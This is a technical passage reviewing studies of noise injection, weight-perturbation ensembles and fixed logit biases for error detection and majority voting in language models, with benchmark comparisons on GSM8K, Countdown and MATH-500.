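A score's reliability is its correlation with the same score recomputed from ten new answers to each problem. If both reliabilities are 0.8, the true correlation is 0.58/0.8, or 0.73. If both are 0.6, it is 0.97, and the two scores measure nearly the same thing. Running each method twice on the same problems would show which reliability is closer to the truth.

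Adding noise mattered more than the kind of noise added. Bell-shaped noise worked as well as uniform noise in the same range. For Llama 3.2 3B on CommonsenseQA, noise that averages zero scored 72.27%, slightly below the 72.83% for noise that only increases values, compared with 70.72% for no noise. Noise helped in the lower, middle or upper layers, although the lower layers tolerated much less of it.

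Using the same random numbers in every chosen layer gave an AUROC of 82.70% on GSM8K, compared with 80.20% for separate numbers in each layer. Liu and colleagues explain that separate noise partly cancels out as the layers add their results to the running vector. If nine layers each add noise directly to that vector, the random part grows ninefold with shared noise but only threefold (√9) with separate noise. Both settings used the same α, so separate noise might have matched that AUROC with a larger α.

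Shuffling the order of the worked examples in the prompt between runs is much simpler and can bring part of the same benefit. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, shuffling raised the AUROC from 77.40% to 78.33%, nearly as much as noise did (78.49%). On CommonsenseQA it brought about two thirds of the gain from noise, but on GSM8K it brought none. Shuffling needs no access to the model's internals, so it would also work with closed models.

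The noise is only loosely connected to a Bayesian posterior. Liu and colleagues argue that the posterior of a model trained on so much text should be narrow, so small random changes are a reasonable substitute. But they chose the size of the noise because it detected errors well on validation questions, so that size does not measure how uncertain the weights remain given the training data.

The results also say little about dropout itself, although it is possible that gentle, well-placed masks would improve error detection in the same way.

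### Votes among networks with random weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, changed the weights themselves, and used the vote to improve answers:

1. Make 5,000 versions of a pretrained model, each with different Gaussian noise on every weight.
2. Have every version answer the same 200 training questions from a task.
3. Keep the 50 versions with the best results.
4. Let those 50 vote on each new question.

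They propose that the weights of a large pretrained model are close to those of many specialist networks, which do better than the original on one task and worse on others. As evidence, they report that random changes to the weights do less harm in larger models. On GSM8K, none of the randomly changed versions of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights matched the original, while 64% of the versions of a 32-billion-weight model matched or beat it. In Bayesian terms, they treat the pretrained weights as the centre of a distribution of useful networks, even though the weights weren't trained for that purpose.

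If this is right, weight noise might reach knowledge that sampling tokens from the original network cannot. But part of the improvement comes from correcting the format of answers. Gan and Isola broke down the vote's 86.7% accuracy on GSM8K for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights. Problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format contributed 19.0 points, and problems that it had not solved contributed 12.3. Changes in format can also affect vote agreement if a program counts a badly formatted answer as different from the same answer in the right format.

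Dufour and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a version that changes no weights. They drew a random number for each token in the vocabulary and added it to that token's logit at every step of every answer. Each set of numbers, called a fixed logit bias, makes the model slightly more likely to use some words and less likely to use others. As in the original method, they kept the 50 biases that did best on 200 questions, generated an answer with each using greedy decoding, and took a vote.

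The table shows results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an equation with a given result. MATH-500 contains competition problems. "Repeat" refers to tests by Dufour and colleagues with the original code, and the last column to their own setting, which allows answers of twice the length:

| Source of the votes | Countdown, original | Countdown, repeat | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, repeat | MATH-500, longer answers |
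|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 64.8% | 66.6% | 60.6% | 51.0% | 63.3% |
| Token sampling | 66.8% | 92.0% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 77.7% |
| Weight noise | 85.0% | 91.8% | 73.7% | 70.0% | 74.7% |
| Logit biases | not tested | 91.6% | not tested | 72.7% | 81.3% |

The original study and the repeat disagree most strikingly about plain token sampling on Countdown. In the original, voting among sampled answers gained only two points, so weight noise looked far better. In the repeat, which used a temperature of 0.7, voting gained 25 points and matched weight noise. The original claim that weight noise beats ordinary voting therefore depends heavily on a weak baseline.

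In the last column, weight noise and logit biases had the same budget of 1,000 candidates and 50 votes. The MATH-500 test has 300 problems because the other 200 were used for selection. Logit biases solved about 244 of the 300, token sampling 233 and weight noise 224. With 5,000 candidates, weight noise solved 242 (80.7%). Under the original settings, across four models and seven tasks, weight noise and logit biases did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 cases. Logit biases were significantly better in three and significantly worse in three.

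Logit biases may have done better than token sampling because they went through a selection step, because they stay the same throughout an answer, or because they were large. For two tokens with nearly equal logits, a Gaussian bias of size σ acts roughly like a temperature of 0.83σ, so the σ of 2 used for this model corresponds to a temperature of about 1.7. However, Gaussian noise is less likely than token sampling to pick a token whose logit is far below the highest. Choosing the best temperature on the test questions would have raised token sampling's score by up to 4.0 points, depending on the task, which is about as large as its deficit on MATH-500.

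For strong models, selecting versions seems to matter less than voting among them. On Countdown, the best single version with weight noise beat the original model by 11 points on the selection questions but by only 2.4 points on new ones. In another test on 200 new questions, selected versions were right 69.7% of the time and random ones 69.4%. With weaker models, selection can help by removing versions that are often wrong. For Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, voting among sampled answers reached at most 34.3% on Countdown at any temperature, compared with 37.4% for selected versions with weight noise.

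### Does weight noise reach anything that token sampling misses?

Noise in the weights can change the text only by changing the logits. Dufour and colleagues tested how simple that change is. For small noise, it should be close to linear:

change in logits ≈ σ J ε

Here ε is the random direction of the weight noise, σ is its size, and J is a matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each logit. The linear formula was tested on some Countdown answers with their text held fixed, at every position where weight noise changed the most likely token. At the noise size used in the experiments, the formula predicted the same new token in 89.7% of cases. The share was 97.5% with a quarter of the noise and 25.3% with six times as much.

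Nearly all the token changes come from small, predictable shifts in the logits rather than a new way of solving the problem. This weakens the idea that specialists are hidden near the original weights, and two other findings weaken it further. Changing a single component in the model's first block recovered at least 85% of the gain on Countdown. In nine of twelve cases, combining weight noise with logit biases did no better than the better of the two alone, although their gains should add up if each produced a different improvement.

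But the linear formula does not make weight noise equivalent to token sampling, because J depends on the question. Let g be the list of effects that each weight has on the leading token's lead over its rival, and let ‖g‖ be its length (the square root of the sum of squares). Weight noise then shifts the lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ‖g‖, and

chance that the rival overtakes ≈ Φ(−lead / (σ‖g‖))

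Suppose σ is 0.001 and the lead is 0.8 on two questions, but ‖g‖ is 400 on the first and 800 on the second. With weight noise, the rival overtakes in 2% of runs on the first question and 16% on the second. Token sampling at T = 1 picks the rival in 31% of runs on both. A fixed random bias on the logits would not distinguish the questions either. Weight noise can therefore reveal how sensitive an answer is to the weights, which the logits of one pass do not show. Dropout masks can do the same, as in the earlier example of two toy networks with equal leads.

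That sensitivity may not indicate missing knowledge. A Bayesian posterior is narrow in the weight directions that the training data determine well and wide in the others, whereas plain Gaussian noise has the same size in every direction. The noise can therefore mark an answer as doubtful because the answer depends strongly on weights that the data determine well. The Laplace approximation addresses this problem, and in most of the adapter tests described earlier it improved calibration much more than dropout did.

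The 89.7% figure is also limited because it comes from one model and one task, and the text stayed fixed during the test. In a real answer, one token that the formula gets wrong can change everything after it.

Gan and Isola, like Dufour and colleagues, measured how often the vote was right, not whether a split vote was a sign of error. One can change without the other. When Liu and colleagues added noise to Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, the accuracy of the vote hardly moved, from 23.6% to 24.1%, while the AUROC for detecting errors rose by 4.6 points. So the finding that logit biases match weight noise in accuracy does not show that they would match it in detecting errors.

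A direct test would add fixed logit biases to the experiment by Liu and colleagues, with the same questions, ten answers per question and equal tuning for every method. If the biases raised the AUROC as much as internal noise did, the noise would probably be helping because it stays the same throughout an answer. If internal noise still did better, the more likely explanation would be that some answers are more sensitive to changes inside the network than others with the same logits, and that these answers are more often wrong.
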